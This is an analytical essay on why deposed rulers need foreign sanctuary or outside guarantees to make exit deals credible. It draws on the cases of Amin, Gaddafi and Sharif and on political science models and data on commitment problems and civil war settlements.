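# Sanctuary states and patrons that shelter deposed leaders

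## Why a ruler who gives up power needs an outsider's protection

Many rulers who lost power to a revolt or an invading army lived out their lives in another country as guests of its government. Others left office under terms that a foreign state or an international body had promised to uphold. An exit deal is an agreement under which a ruler gives up power in return for safety, and often for money or status. His successor is whoever holds power after him, and a sanctuary state, or host, is a country that lets him live on its territory and refuses to hand him over. Political scientists study these arrangements because a ruler who sees no safe way out has good reason to prolong fighting that mostly kills other people.

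Idi Amin, who had seized power in Uganda in 1971, sent troops into Tanzania in October 1978 and tried to annex part of it. The Tanzanians drove them back and by April 1979 had reached the outskirts of Kampala, the Ugandan capital. Muammar Gaddafi, the ruler of Libya, had sent soldiers to help defend Amin, and the Tanzanians planned their attack to leave the road east open so that the Libyans could go home. Amin escaped by the same road. He went to Libya, then Iraq, and finally Saudi Arabia, which let him settle on the condition that he stayed out of politics, according to CBS News' *Idi Amin Dead*. Human rights groups estimated that between 100,000 and 500,000 people were killed under his rule. Human Rights Watch (2003) complained that he had never been held to account, and he died in a Saudi hospital a few weeks later, in August 2003.

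Thirty-two years after Amin's flight, Gaddafi himself was under attack. Protests in February 2011 had grown into an armed uprising, and NATO was bombing his forces. Libya's neighbours and several Western governments urged him to step down and seek asylum, but he stayed. On 20 October he tried to leave the besieged town of Sirte in a convoy of about fifty vehicles. NATO aircraft hit the convoy, and fighters from the city of Misrata caught him beside a drainage pipe. Human Rights Watch's *Death of a Dictator* (2012) describes how they stabbed him with a bayonet and beat him. He appeared lifeless by the time they loaded him into an ambulance, but it remains unclear whether he died from the beating, shrapnel from a grenade thrown by his own bodyguard, or a later gunshot.

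### The commitment problem

With hindsight, Gaddafi chose badly. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, put the war's casualties at 30,000 and suppose that the Western powers would also have preferred a deal. If both sides stood to gain from a deal, why did they not reach one?

A ruler who gives up power faces what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides want fails because one side will later be able to break it and gain by doing so. While the ruler still has soldiers, a promise of safety is an easy way for the opposition to get them off the streets. Once he has gone, the opposition no longer needs anything from him. Punishing him may please voters and satisfy his victims, and it removes a rival who might come back. A promise of safety holds only as long as breaking it would hurt the successor more than it helped, and the ruler's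 departure reduces that harm. He can foresee this, so he turns down an offer he would have accepted if he could have relied on it. This can happen even when both sides are rational and the offer is sincere.

Libya in the summer of 2011 shows how such an offer can look to the ruler. Around the start of June the rebels' governing body, the National Transitional Council, sent Gaddafi terms through the United Nations, and a month later it still had no reply, according to VOA's *Libyan Rebel Chief* (2011). On 3 July the council's head, Mustafa Abdel Jalil, told a reporter that Gaddafi could resign, order his soldiers to withdraw, and then live abroad or in Libya as he chose. If he stayed in Libya, the council would pick the place and foreigners would supervise his movements. The next day the council said, in a statement in Abdel Jalil's name, that there was "no escape clause for Gaddafi" and that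 he must face justice. Chikhi (2011) reported both the offer and the later statement in *Rebel leader withdraws offer to let Gaddafi stay in Libya if he steps down*.

On 27 July Abdel Jalil told journalists that the period of the proposal had passed, which suggests that the council had treated it as open for some time after ruling it out. He explained that the council could not ignore that the people who had stood against Gaddafi wanted him out. Four weeks later Abdel Jalil backed a reward of two million dinars for Gaddafi's capture, dead or alive. Emirates 24/7's *Dead or alive* reported that he also offered an amnesty to any member of the inner circle who killed or captured Gaddafi.

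Gaddafi never accepted the terms, so this was not a broken exit deal. DW's *Libyan diplomats expelled* (2011) reports Abdel Jalil's complaint about a counter-proposal for the two sides to share the government. Perhaps Gaddafi thought he could still win, or at least force a stalemate. The commitment problem explains why a ruler in his position would have been sensible to refuse, but not necessarily why Gaddafi did. Even if he had accepted, and Abdel Jalil had been sincere on 3 July, Abdel Jalil could make promises only for people who obeyed him. The men who caught Gaddafi belonged to militias from Misrata. A year later the authorities had investigated none of the killings at Sirte, which Human Rights Watch took, at least in part, as a sign that they did not control the militias.

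### The protections on offer

A ruler who wants more than a bare promise can ask for several kinds of protection. People often treat them as the same, but they differ in who grants them and who can take them away.

| Protection | What it is | Who gives it | Who can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty | A promise not to punish past acts, usually in the form of a law | The successor | The successor, or a later government, parliament or court at home |
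| Immunity | A legal bar to putting a person on trial, often because of an office he holds or held | The home country's constitution or lawmakers | Whoever can change or reinterpret the law at home; a court abroad may not honour it |
| Asylum | Permission to live in another country, out of reach of the people he fears | The host | The host |
| Refusal of extradition | A decision not to surrender a person to a state that wants to try or punish him | The host's government or courts | The same host, at the next request or after a change of government |
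| Outside guarantee | An undertaking to make the sides keep an exit deal | A guarantor, which may be a state or an international body | The guarantor, by failing to act when someone breaks the deal |

Amnesty and immunity are both granted by a ruler's own country, which can later revoke them. An amnesty forgives acts and may cover thousands of people, while immunity shields a person from the courts whatever he did, often only while he holds a certain post. Amnesties also have legal limits. When Libya's new rulers passed a law in 2012 giving their own fighters an amnesty for acts done in the service of the revolution, Human Rights Watch objected that international law forbids amnesty for war crimes, crimes against humanity and torture. If that is right, an amnesty gives the least protection to rulers accused of these crimes, who have the most to fear.

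A host state can grant a former ruler asylum and can also refuse to extradite him, that is, to formally surrender him to another state. The two tend to go together, but he can have one without the other. A host may admit him today and surrender him in ten years, when his old country makes a request that the host finds worth granting. Or it may never give him any official status and still turn down every request for him. Asylum lets him into the country, but in the end he needs the host to refuse extradition.

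An outside guarantee can cover a former ruler who stays in his own country, where his successor is able to harm him. The guarantor's role is to ensure that the successor would face consequences for doing so.

### Why promises made at home are weak

An opposition may offer a ruler a pardon because it hopes to withdraw it later. In *El destino de los dictadores tras el poder*, Escribà-Folch (2008) models the ruler's fate as a game between him and the opposition that has replaced him. The opposition moves first and can pardon him, kill him, or try to punish him by trial, prison or house arrest. If it tries to punish him, he can submit, fight or flee. He wins a fight with probability *w*, which represents his remaining strength. He escapes with probability *h*, the chance that a country takes him in rather than turning him away or extraditing him.

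In this game the opposition would rather pardon the ruler and keep him at home than let him go into exile, because he might return with an army. If he stays, he also remains within reach of the courts, and the opposition may hope to try him once the new regime is secure. The ruler also prefers a pardon to exile. But if the opposition pardons him because he is still strong, the pardon protects him only for about as long as he stays strong.

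In the model, the opposition tries a very weak ruler, because he cannot resist, and pardons a very strong one. Its best move is to kill a ruler in between, who is too strong to try safely but too weak to force a pardon. The game has a single round, so it does not follow a ruler's decline over time, but one who disarms in stages in return for promises could enter this dangerous range. A ruler who looks very likely to escape may also be in danger, because the opposition may prefer to kill him before he can leave.

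Albertus and Menaldo argue that the opposition leaders who negotiate a transition may be tempted to break its terms once they hold office. Democracy also brings in politicians who took no part in the negotiations, and they feel even less bound because they promised nothing and got nothing in return. By the time these newcomers win office, the danger that the pact averted is a memory, but living victims of the crimes it covered still vote. Albertus and Menaldo expect the strongest pressure to prosecute to come from such newcomers as the transition recedes. A ruler who can judge the character of the leaders he negotiates with can hardly judge that of whoever will be in office fifteen years later.

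### Pacts that held

Some scholars have concluded that domestic pacts are nearly worthless. Albertus and Menaldo cite the political scientist Barbara Geddes, who argued in 1999 that nobody can enforce such pacts after democratisation. But they argue that a ruler can leave behind more than a promise if he writes the constitution under which his successors will have to govern.

Chile is a clear example of an outgoing regime that secured protections at home. The democracy that began there in 1990 operated under General Augusto Pinochet's constitution, which made members of the old regime senators for life, tilted the electoral system towards its supporters and let the military choose its own commander. South Africa's 1993 constitution entitled the outgoing National Party to a share in the government for a term set to run from 1994 to 1999, and protected soldiers, police and civil servants from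 replacement. In Bulgaria, prosecutors charged the former communist leader Andrey Lukanov with corruption, but his party, which held only 44 per cent of the seats in parliament, got the government to drop the charges.

A democracy puts up with such a constitution partly because changing it takes a broad coalition, which is hard to assemble. The text also helps the old guard coordinate, because if the government violates it, every officer and party boss knows at the same moment to resist. A government that ignores clauses it dislikes encourages others to do the same with clauses it needs. The old elite can also use the seats and money it has kept to win more of both. Some pacts are backed by the threat of force. Albertus and Menaldo quote the economist Daniel Sutter's point that an army that could intervene again can make the other side comply.

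They tested the idea on 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004. In 54 of them, the new democracy inherited its constitution from the dictatorship, and five of the departing rulers (about 9 per cent) suffered exile, prison or death within a year. In the other 59, fourteen rulers (about 24 per cent) did. The gap is large, but it is based on only nineteen rulers who met one of these fates.

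Strong rulers may both impose constitutions and escape punishment, in which case the constitution itself may not be what protects them. To address this, Albertus and Menaldo predict which countries will inherit a constitution from the age of the state and whether its legislature had real power under the dictatorship. They assume that these two facts affect the ruler's fate only through the constitution. The result still holds, but the assumption is open to doubt. Countries with old states and working legislatures may treat their former rulers mildly for other reasons, and their statistical test would miss a flaw common to both measures.

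Albertus and Menaldo follow each ruler for only one year, but the danger often comes later. Escribà-Folch points out that proceedings against Pinochet, Alberto Fujimori of Peru and Hissène Habré of Chad began many years after they left power. Albertus and Menaldo also count exile as a punishment, although for Amin it was a rescue.

A constitution binds only the country that has it. Pinochet's constitutional arrangements were still in force in Chile when British police arrested him in 1998, which Krcmaric, in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, calls the first arrest of a former leader in a foreign state for international human rights crimes. Most fallen rulers never had the option of constitutional protection. By Escribà-Folch's count, only 29 per cent of the dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2000 gave way to a democratic government. The rest faced another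 autocrat, whom a constitution would hardly restrain. Even where democracy does follow, a caretaker government may cancel the pact before it is firmly established, or the ruler's own lieutenants may turn on him for risking their safety. Rulers who had built the regime around themselves also fared worse in Albertus and Menaldo's data than those who had ruled through a party or an army. Pacts at home suit rulers who leave early, while they are still strong and have institutions behind them. Amin in April 1979 and Gaddafi in October 2011 were in no position to write a constitution.

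### What is left to ask of an outsider

A ruler like that needs a protector whom the successor does not command, and needs that protection for a long time. In July 2003, Amin was in a coma, and his family wanted to bring him home before he died. Yoweri Museveni, who had been president of Uganda for seventeen years, replied that the body could return for burial, but that he would arrest Amin if he came back "breathing or conscious", as Dawn's *Idi Amin stirs debate from death bed* reported. Uganda was still unsafe for Amin twenty-four years after he lost power, and Saudi Arabia was still sheltering him.

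A ruler who turns to an outsider still depends on someone else's promise. A host can change its mind, as a successor can, and a guarantor can fail to act. In Escribà-Folch's game, the outsider is only a number, *h*, fixed by the state of the world before anyone moves, and the game ends once a country has taken the ruler in. This leaves open why an outsider would protect a fallen ruler, who is often hated and has little left to offer, and what makes the protection last in the years after he arrives, when the host's interests or government may change.

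## Shelter and guarantee: two ways an outsider can make an exit deal hold

An outsider can protect a fallen ruler by sheltering him where the successor cannot reach him, or by guaranteeing the deal, which means making the successor worse off if it breaks its promise.

Shelter protects a deposed leader even if his successor still wants to harm him. It requires territory that the successor's soldiers, agents and courts cannot reach, and a host that keeps refusing to surrender him. Others besides the successor may also demand him. Nigeria took in Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, in 2003 and later handed him to an international court. Rulers seem to be aware of this risk. *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?* (Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch, 2017) finds that fleeing dictators tend to avoid democracies, where the law and public opinion can turn against them, unless the democracy is a major power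 allied to them.

A guarantee leaves the ruler within his successor's reach, so the guarantor must be able and willing to punish the successor for breaking his promise, and must still be there when he breaks it. A great power with no stake in the country may be able to punish him but unwilling to, and a peacekeeping force that was able and willing may have left by then.

A guarantee protects a deposed ruler only if it deters his successor from harming him. If the successor shoots him anyway, the guarantor can keep its word by imposing sanctions, but they come too late to save him. A guarantee also works only on people who can weigh consequences and control their own men. A threat to punish the National Transitional Council might not have saved Gaddafi from the Misrata militias, but a host across the border could have protected him from both the council and the militias.

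Shelter and a guarantee can go together, as they did in 2017 when Yahya Jammeh of Gambia left for Equatorial Guinea, backed by a declaration from three international bodies.

### A worked example

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a ruler is losing a civil war. If he fights on, he has a 30 per cent chance of winning, worth +100 to him, and a 70 per cent chance of losing everything, worth −100. Fighting on is therefore worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 100 = −40, and he should accept any exit worth more than that.

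The leader can stay at home under the successor's promise, which is worth +40 to him if the successor keeps it and −100 if not. If the chance of betrayal is *p*, staying is worth 40 − 140*p*, which is better than −40 as long as *p* is below four-sevenths, or about 57 per cent. He can also go into exile, which is worth only +20 even when it is safe, because he loses his country and most of his influence, and −100 if the host hands him over. If the chance of being handed over is *q*, exile is worth 20 − 120*q*, so he accepts if *q* is below 50 per cent.

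These thresholds are high enough that a losing ruler should accept protection with little better than an even chance of holding. Larcom, Sarr and Willems (2013) make a similar point in *What shall we do with the bad dictator?* about why dictators kept accepting offers after Nigeria gave up Taylor. An offer at least buys time, and there is a good chance that nobody will ever prosecute. They also think that a promise with international backing binds its makers more than a local amnesty does.

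The thresholds fall quickly if the war is going well for the leader. If he has a 60 per cent chance of winning, fighting on is worth +20, the same as perfectly safe exile, so no host can tempt him to leave. He would stay at home under a promise only if the chance of betrayal were below one in seven. By the time exile looks attractive to him, his opponents may be so close to victory that they have little reason to offer it.

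Exile also has to be safer than staying at home before he will choose it. If betrayal at home and surrender abroad are equally likely, he does better at home. If he is certain his host won't surrender him, he will stay at home only if he is at least 86 per cent sure his successor won't betray him. An outsider can therefore get him to leave power by reducing either risk. A firm host lowers the risk of surrender (*q*), and a guarantor lowers the risk of betrayal (*p*), which it can do only by changing the successor's calculation.

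Suppose the successor gains 30 by breaking its word and would lose 50 if the guarantor punished it. If the successor puts the chance of punishment at *r*, its expected loss is 50*r*, which exceeds 30 only when *r* is above 60 per cent. A successor that sees an even chance of punishment will therefore break the deal. If the penalty were 100, a chance of just over 30 per cent would be enough, so a strong guarantor can be less reliable than a weak one and still deter the successor. A penalty below 30 will not deter this successor even if it is certain.

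The successor can also wait until the guarantor loses interest. Suppose the guarantor is 80 per cent likely to act in the first year, while it still has troops in the capital, and 40 per cent likely ten years later. The expected penalty falls from 40 to 20, and at some point in between it no longer deters betrayal. The gain from betrayal might shrink as well, because an old ex-ruler without followers is less of a threat, but Albertus and Menaldo expected the pressure to prosecute to grow with time. A ruler weighing a guarantee should ask how likely the guarantor is to act in the year it is least interested, since a patient successor would move then.

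### Walter's forty-one civil wars

The best-known evidence for guarantees comes from research on civil wars, where whole armies face the same choice as the ruler in the example. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), by the political scientist Barbara Walter, starts from the finding that 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did.

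States that make peace can withdraw behind their borders and keep their armies, so if the other side cheats, they are no worse off than before. The sides in a civil war have to merge into one country with one army, so each must give up the means to defend itself. They can disarm gradually and at the same pace, but this only postpones the moment when one of them could destroy the other. Walter argued that they often agree on land, elections and offices and then go back to war because neither can trust the other while they disarm.

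She tested this on forty-one civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990, using the criteria of the Correlates of War project, an academic database. She counted a settlement as successful if the sides had bargained over it, it left the opposition in existence, and it ended the war for at least five years. She defined a guarantee as any explicit or implicit promise by an outside power to protect the adversaries while they carried out the treaty.

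| Outside guarantee | Wars | Successful settlements | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 2 | Colombia 1958, Yemen 1970 |
| A leader's public promise | 1 | 1 | Sudan 1972 |
| At least 500 soldiers | 3 | 3 | Dominican Republic 1965, Zimbabwe 1979, Nicaragua 1989 |
| At least 10,000 soldiers | 2 | 2 | Lebanon 1958 and 1976 |

All six wars with a guarantee ended in a settlement, compared with two of the thirty-five without one. Walter thinks the two exceptions, Colombia and Yemen, support her argument. Small bands of armed peasants did most of the fighting in Colombia, and the royalists in Yemen had to hire tribes for each operation, so neither country had rival armies to disband.

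The other explanations Walter tried did much less well. Wars over ethnicity or over things that are difficult to divide were no harder to settle than others. Only half of the successful settlements had a mediator. She credits the Zimbabwe agreement to Britain's willingness to send troops, though many people credit the skill of Lord Carrington, who chaired the talks in London. Robert Mugabe, who led one of the rebel armies, told an interviewer that the British and Commonwealth soldiers at his men's assembly points were "really vital" because they kept the Rhodesian forces from attacking.

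Foreign governments may offer guarantees only where talks are already going well, in which case the settlements might have happened anyway. Walter addressed this objection in two ways. First, she looked only at the seventeen wars in which the sides had seriously negotiated. All six negotiations with a guarantee succeeded, compared with two of the other eleven, and the correlation between guarantee and settlement fell only from 0.84 to 0.78. Second, she looked for agreements that had settled the political questions but lacked outside protection. Uganda's government and rebels signed one in December 1985 that created a joint army and divided the seats on the military council. They wanted peacekeepers from Kenya, Tanzania, Britain and Canada, but Britain and Canada declined, and nobody carried out the terms. In Chad, the parties to an August 1979 accord formed a government of national unity,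 but the African force that was to protect it failed to arrive on time. The government collapsed by March 1980, and the war went on for another seven years.

This reply is good but incomplete. Restricting the sample to wars with negotiations removes the hopeless cases, but outsiders could still have picked the most promising of the seventeen. Britain and Canada may have stayed out of Uganda because they expected the accord to fail. The Ugandan and Chadian cases do show that agreement on political terms alone was not enough, which is the more important part of Walter's claim.

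There are other reasons for caution. There are only six cases, and in the two with the largest forces it is hard to tell a guaranteed settlement from an imposed one, as Walter concedes. Lebanon's civil war continued, with interruptions, until 1990 despite the 1976 settlement. Five years is also a short time for a ruler who, like Amin, may need protection for more than twenty.

Walter's conditions for a believable guarantor fit the individual ruler well. The outside state needs its own interest in the deal, such as an alliance, an investment or an old colonial tie, and enough force to punish whoever cheats. It also has to show that it means to act, for example by placing soldiers where an attack would hit them. It should then stay until the new government and the new army exist. Laos and Vietnam went back to war after outside forces withdrew on a declared date. Walter also expects promises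 made through international organisations to be weaker, because any wavering member makes the whole promise look doubtful.

The guarantor did not have to be neutral. White Rhodesians regarded Britain as being on their side, and Walter thinks this made them more willing to accept a government they would not control. The guarantor did not always need many troops either. The better a group can protect itself under the new order, the less outside help it needs. In Sudan, the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, only promised that returning rebels would not be harmed, but the treaty gave the South its own government and tax revenue and half the places in the army's southern command. In Lebanon in 1958, the political terms were limited, but fourteen thousand American soldiers backed them. Walter found no case in which a generous treaty made up for having no guarantor at all. Nigeria's government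 offered the rebel Ibo population an amnesty, a share of federal jobs and mostly Ibo police in Ibo areas, but the Ibos did not believe the offer and no settlement followed.

A ruler can fly out with his family, but shelter is seldom available to an army or to a population of millions, such as the Ibos. A guarantee is then the only outside protection left. The negotiators on Zimbabwe still found some shelter for both sides in case the guarantee failed. White settlers kept dual citizenship with Britain, and many of the rebels' assembly points were near the borders with Mozambique and Zambia.

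### Binding both sides

The ruler, like the successor, might break an exit deal, in which he usually promises to stay away and keep out of politics. Once he is abroad with his money and contacts, the successor cannot hold him to that promise, and may therefore refuse to let him go at all.

A host can deal with much of this because it controls the guest's passport, visitors and access to journalists. It can also impose a silence condition, a demand that the guest keep out of politics and the media, as Saudi Arabia did when it required Amin to stay out of politics. Such a condition protects the successor as well as the host. An outsider that both sides need can thus hold each of them to its word, as Saudi Arabia tried to do for Pakistan.

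In 1999 General Pervez Musharraf, the head of Pakistan's army, overthrew the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif. Sharif had dismissed Musharraf and ordered that a plane carrying him and 198 other passengers be diverted. A court ruled that this was hijacking and sentenced Sharif to life in prison, and another added fourteen years for corruption. Sharif was now his successor's prisoner and had no army to bargain with, so he had only his friends abroad to rely on.

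On 1 December 2000 Pakistan's president, on Musharraf's advice, remitted both prison sentences. The next day Sharif signed a "Confidentiality and Hold Harmless Agreement". In the passage quoted in *Govt Submits Sharif’s Exile Document in Supreme Court* (Masood 2007), he agreed to stay out of Pakistan for ten years and to live in a country he had approved, which he could leave to travel as long as he returned there. According to Dawn's *Nawaz pardon documents placed before apex court*, he also gave up politics and business for the ten years and promised not to name the country involved or the "gentleman" who had negotiated for him.

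The country was Saudi Arabia and the gentleman was the Lebanese politician Rafik Hariri. Prince Muqrin bin Abdul Aziz, the head of Saudi intelligence, told the American ambassador this in September 2007, according to a leaked cable described in Dawn's *Nawaz Sharif feared arrest after deportation in ’07* (2011). Muqrin added that the parties had agreed verbally to discuss a shorter term after five years. This may explain the Sharifs' claim, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Thwarted return of ousted politician Nawaz Sharif roils Pakistan*, that the agreement had been valid for only five years.

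Sharif denied in 2007 that there had been any deal. His brother Shahbaz, who had signed a similar paper, did not deny signing but told Dawn that the family had signed with guns pointed at their heads. When a minister published the agreement in 2012, their party called it a fake (Gishkori, 2012, *NRO fallout*). It seems fairly certain that some agreement existed, since the Saudis and Hariri's son publicly confirmed it. It is less clear whether a man serving a life sentence can sign such an agreement freely, although Pakistan's Supreme Court held in 2008 that Sharif's departure was not "forced exile".

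According to Dawn, only the two brothers signed, but the minister claimed that Musharraf had signed as well. If Dawn is right, the document contained promises by one side only. Musharraf had done his part by releasing Sharif from prison, and Sharif then owed him ten years of silence. Usually the ruler gives up power first and has to trust his successor to keep the deal. Here the successor had to trust the deposed ruler, so the Saudi guarantee was worth at least as much to Musharraf as to Sharif. The Saudis may also have held the original documents. When the case came to court in August 2007, the government had only photocopies, and its lawyers asked for three weeks to fetch the originals from a "friendly country".

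On 23 August seven judges ruled unanimously that the Sharif brothers had "an inalienable right to enter and remain in country", and they forbade the authorities to obstruct their return. The attorney general had admitted that no Pakistani law kept the Sharifs out. He relied instead on the agreement, which he called "tripartite", and warned that breaking it would damage relations with the other country. Dawn also reported his remark that the Sharifs could lose the benefits they had received under it, chiefly the remission of Nawaz's sentences.

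Two weeks later Muqrin and Hariri's son Saad flew in, met Musharraf for two and a half hours, and waved a copy of the agreement at a press conference. When a reporter asked about the Supreme Court, Muqrin replied, according to Dawn, "Which comes first, the agreement or the Supreme Court ruling?" Hussain's *Relegated to the Sidelines* reports that Muqrin had also telephoned Sharif several times to tell him that he would be on a plane back to Saudi Arabia as soon as he landed.

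Sharif flew to Islamabad anyway, landing on 10 September 2007, and paramilitary troops surrounded his plane. Officials charged him with corruption, put him in a helicopter and then flew him to Jeddah. Saudi intelligence officers and diplomats were at the airport. Human Rights Watch's *Pakistan* (2007) condemned both governments for violating international law and, in Musharraf's case, for defying Pakistan's highest court.

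The Saudis had enforced the deal within hours, against the man they were sheltering. The threat had not deterred him because, in the terms of the worked example, the penalty was almost certain but small. Sharif did fear that the Saudis would arrest him on arrival, but Muqrin met him at the airport and offered him a palace or his own house, and he chose the house. JURIST's *Sharif's Lawless Deportation from Pakistan* (2007) quotes the Musharraf government's argument that Sharif would also lose credibility, since no friendly state would ever believe an agreement of his again. With an election coming, he perhaps thought it worth risking a flight back to the life he had been leading.

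Accounts differ on what the Saudis and Musharraf had agreed would happen after the deportation. Unnamed diplomatic sources told Dawn that Sharif would have to surrender his travel documents and serve the remaining three years. DNA's *Saudis push Musharraf to allow Sharif into Pakistan* cites other unnamed diplomats, who said that Musharraf had promised to let him home after 15 November. The shorter term fits better with what Muqrin told the ambassador two days after the deportation. He said that Sharif would stay until after the elections, which Muqrin expected in November, with some restrictions "for a short while".

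In November Musharraf travelled to Saudi Arabia. A leader of Sharif's party told Dawn that Musharraf asked the king to keep Sharif away until the election, and that the Saudis refused because they did not want to help shut out one former prime minister when another, Benazir Bhutto, had been allowed home. According to *Sharif returns to Pakistan* (2007), an agency report in The Financial Express, Musharraf reluctantly gave way to King Abdullah, who was embarrassed by the kingdom's part in the exile. On 25 November Sharif landed in Lahore, where thousands of supporters were waiting. His party had said he would travel on the king's plane.

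That day Sharif moved from shelter to something closer to a guarantee. He was within Musharraf's reach, eleven weeks after officials had charged him with corruption, but JURIST's *Ex-Pakistan PM Sharif returns from exile to contest elections under emergency* (2007) reported that Musharraf's spokesman promised he would be "a free man" this time. Arresting him would have offended the Saudi king, who had just sent him home. It would also have angered the crowds and spoiled an election in which Bhutto was free to take part, so Saudi backing was not the only reason he was safe.

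The agreement kept Sharif out of prison and out of Pakistan for almost seven years. It ended three years early because the guarantor changed its mind, and Musharraf could do little about it. Muqrin had told the ambassador that the king regarded both men as friends but thought Musharraf was better suited to deal with terrorism. An outsider strong enough to hold both sides to a deal can also release one of them when the outsider's interests change, and the other side has nobody to appeal to.

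By September 2009 Musharraf was himself out of office, and Sharif was demanding that he be tried for treason. King Abdullah received Musharraf in Riyadh, reportedly after sending a plane to London for him. Dawn reported speculation that the Saudis would press Sharif to drop the demand, but a spokesman for Sharif's party denied that the Saudis had asked for this.

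## Why states take in fallen rulers

Sheltering a fallen ruler is usually expensive and embarrassing. Saudi Arabia had ties to both Sharif and Musharraf and could use those ties to settle their quarrel, but many hosts take in rulers who can no longer do anything for them. A host's reasons matter to the ruler, because a host whose reason soon lapses may later give him up.

### Where they go

Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2017) collected data on the destinations of every dictator who has gone into exile since 1946. Fifty-two countries have hosted at least one, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, Argentina and France have hosted the most, with at least five each. Saudi Arabia is not among these five, although a human rights group warned in 2011 that it was fast becoming a "refuge for dictators" (Byrnes, *Exile, sweet exile*, 2011).

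They also looked at what made a country a likely destination. Rulers from the developing world went overwhelmingly to their country's former coloniser. Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa (2022), summarising the study in *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders*, note that distance and alliances matter too. Dictators avoid democracies but make an exception for allied major powers, which would explain how the United States, Britain and France can all be among the top destinations.

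These data offer little evidence of why the hosts agreed, because they record only where each ruler ended up. That outcome depends on both whether the ruler was willing to go there and whether the government let him in. When Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali fled Tunisia in 2011, he tried France first, was refused, and was in Saudi Arabia by the next morning. A list of destinations shows only that Saudi Arabia took him in.

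Each pattern also fits more than one motive. A former colonial power may admit a ruler because he served its interests, but he may have asked to go there because he speaks the language and owns a house in the capital. A neighbouring country may want influence over his successor, or he may go there because it is easy to reach. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch mostly explain the patterns from the ruler's side, as a search for a state that can protect him for a long time. Learning what hosts wanted requires looking at what particular hosts did, especially when their possible motives conflicted.

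### Seven possible motives

A host may have several motives at once and is likely to announce only the respectable ones. It helps to work out in advance how each motive would lead a host to behave.

The first motive is to end a crisis cheaply. A villa and an allowance cost much less than a civil war that sends refugees across the border or draws in foreign troops. A host with this motive would probably make its offer while the ruler can still fight, and would probably care what happens in the country he is leaving. It has no reason to take in a ruler who has already been completely defeated.

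A patron, meaning an outside state that supported the ruler while he was in office, may shelter him to show its other clients that it repays loyalty. If it abandons him, they may look for another patron. A state with this motive would take him in even after he has lost everything, and let people see that he is living well, but it would have no such reason to help a ruler it had never supported. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch point out that the end of the Cold War removed the superpowers' incentives to host fallen rulers from around the world. That fits this motive, since the superpowers no longer had to compete for clients.

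A host can also use a former ruler as leverage against his successor, by threatening to let him go home or offering to hand him over in return for something it wants. The threat is credible because exiled leaders often return. Kubota and colleagues followed 91 leaders who went into exile after political upheavals between 1970 and 2014, and found that 58 per cent had returned. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2023), in *I'll Be Back?*, argue that exiled rulers can increase conflict in the countries they left. A host that wanted this leverage would let the former ruler keep his contacts and speak publicly, at least while it was on bad terms with his successor.

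A state may take in a fallen ruler to stop him from revealing its secrets, such as covert operations the two ran together or payments to its politicians. A host with this motive would isolate him and, above all, resist any trial at which he might talk. The motive is hard to confirm because a well-kept secret leaves little evidence, and because isolating a guest also serves other purposes.

Autocrats may shelter fallen dictators out of sympathy, or because they dislike the precedent of a people punishing its ruler. If so, they are likely to take in even dictators who were never their allies, but not elected politicians whom dictators have overthrown.

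A government may shelter a fallen ruler because it believes that religion or custom obliges it to protect anyone who asks. The evidence for this motive is stronger when the government dislikes the ruler and still refuses to give him up despite the trouble he brings, because it would have admitted a useful ruler without any such belief.

Money is the easiest motive to check, since one can ask whether the guest pays the host or the host pays the guest.

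### Amin in Jeddah

Idi Amin had little to offer anyone by the time he reached Saudi Arabia. The Libyans had airlifted him out of Uganda in 1979 with two wives and a dozen children, according to The Independent. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported that Gaddafi rejected him eight months later. In May 1980, The Press' *'Amin in Jeddah'* (1980) relayed a news magazine's report that diplomats had seen him in Jeddah, where he and his entourage, including nineteen children, were living at a hotel and may have taken over a whole floor. Amin was a Muslim, and Byrnes mentions that he had performed the hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, with King Faisal in 1972. Faisal had been dead for five years when Amin arrived, so the reigning king had not himself incurred any personal debt to Amin.

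The Saudi government housed the family in a villa and gave Amin a monthly allowance, two cars and a telephone. In return, he was to avoid the press and give up politics, according to a January 1989 news report republished by The Uganda Today. Johnson (1998), in *Life Uneasy for Fallen Dictators*, writes that the Saudis also paid for drivers, cooks and maids.

Amin did not keep his side of the bargain for long. When army officers seized power in Uganda in 1985, he used two telephone interviews from Jeddah to offer them help if they let exiles return and to tell them to free all political detainees, according to the Los Angeles Times article *‘I Am Very Powerful,’ Ex-Dictator Tells Military Mutineers*. Asked whether he might go back himself, he said everybody wants to go home.

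In January 1989 Idi Amin left Saudi Arabia on a false passport with one of his sons and flew to Kinshasa, the capital of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo). Hotel employees recognised him, and according to Deseret News he kept up his false identity even while police questioned him. Uganda demanded his extradition. Zaire refused to keep him and sent him to Senegal to catch a flight to Riyadh, but Saudi officials stopped him from boarding, and Senegal sent him back to Kinshasa. An Arab ambassador in Riyadh told the press that Amin had stretched "the rules of Saudi hospitality to the limits" and would not be allowed back, but the Saudis readmitted him around the beginning of February.

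This was the Saudis' best opportunity to be rid of Amin. He had left voluntarily and broken the terms of his stay, so they could have left him in Zaire without surrendering anyone. The Saudi government did not comment publicly, so its reasons for taking him back are unclear. It may have felt an obligation to Amin, who had been its guest for nine years and still had his wife and 22 of his children in Jeddah. It may also have thought he would cause less trouble in a Jeddah villa than looking for an army in central Africa. Neither explanation depends on Amin being useful to the Saudis.

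Idi Amin gave the Saudis further cause for complaint. The Irish Times reported in *Amin reportedly banished* that they were thought to have confined him to Mecca after he was accused of organising an arms shipment to northern Uganda. The newspaper had no confirmation, but thought the move could only be a punishment because Mecca was more spartan than Jeddah. When the Italian journalist Riccardo Orizio visited him in 1997, however, Amin was living in Jeddah, where he swam at the Hilton in the mornings and then went to another hotel for a massage. Orizio asked whether he had any regrets, and he answered, "No, only nostalgia." He died in a Jeddah hospital on 16 August 2003, after twenty-three years as a guest of the kingdom.

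### Ben Ali and the Tunisian requests

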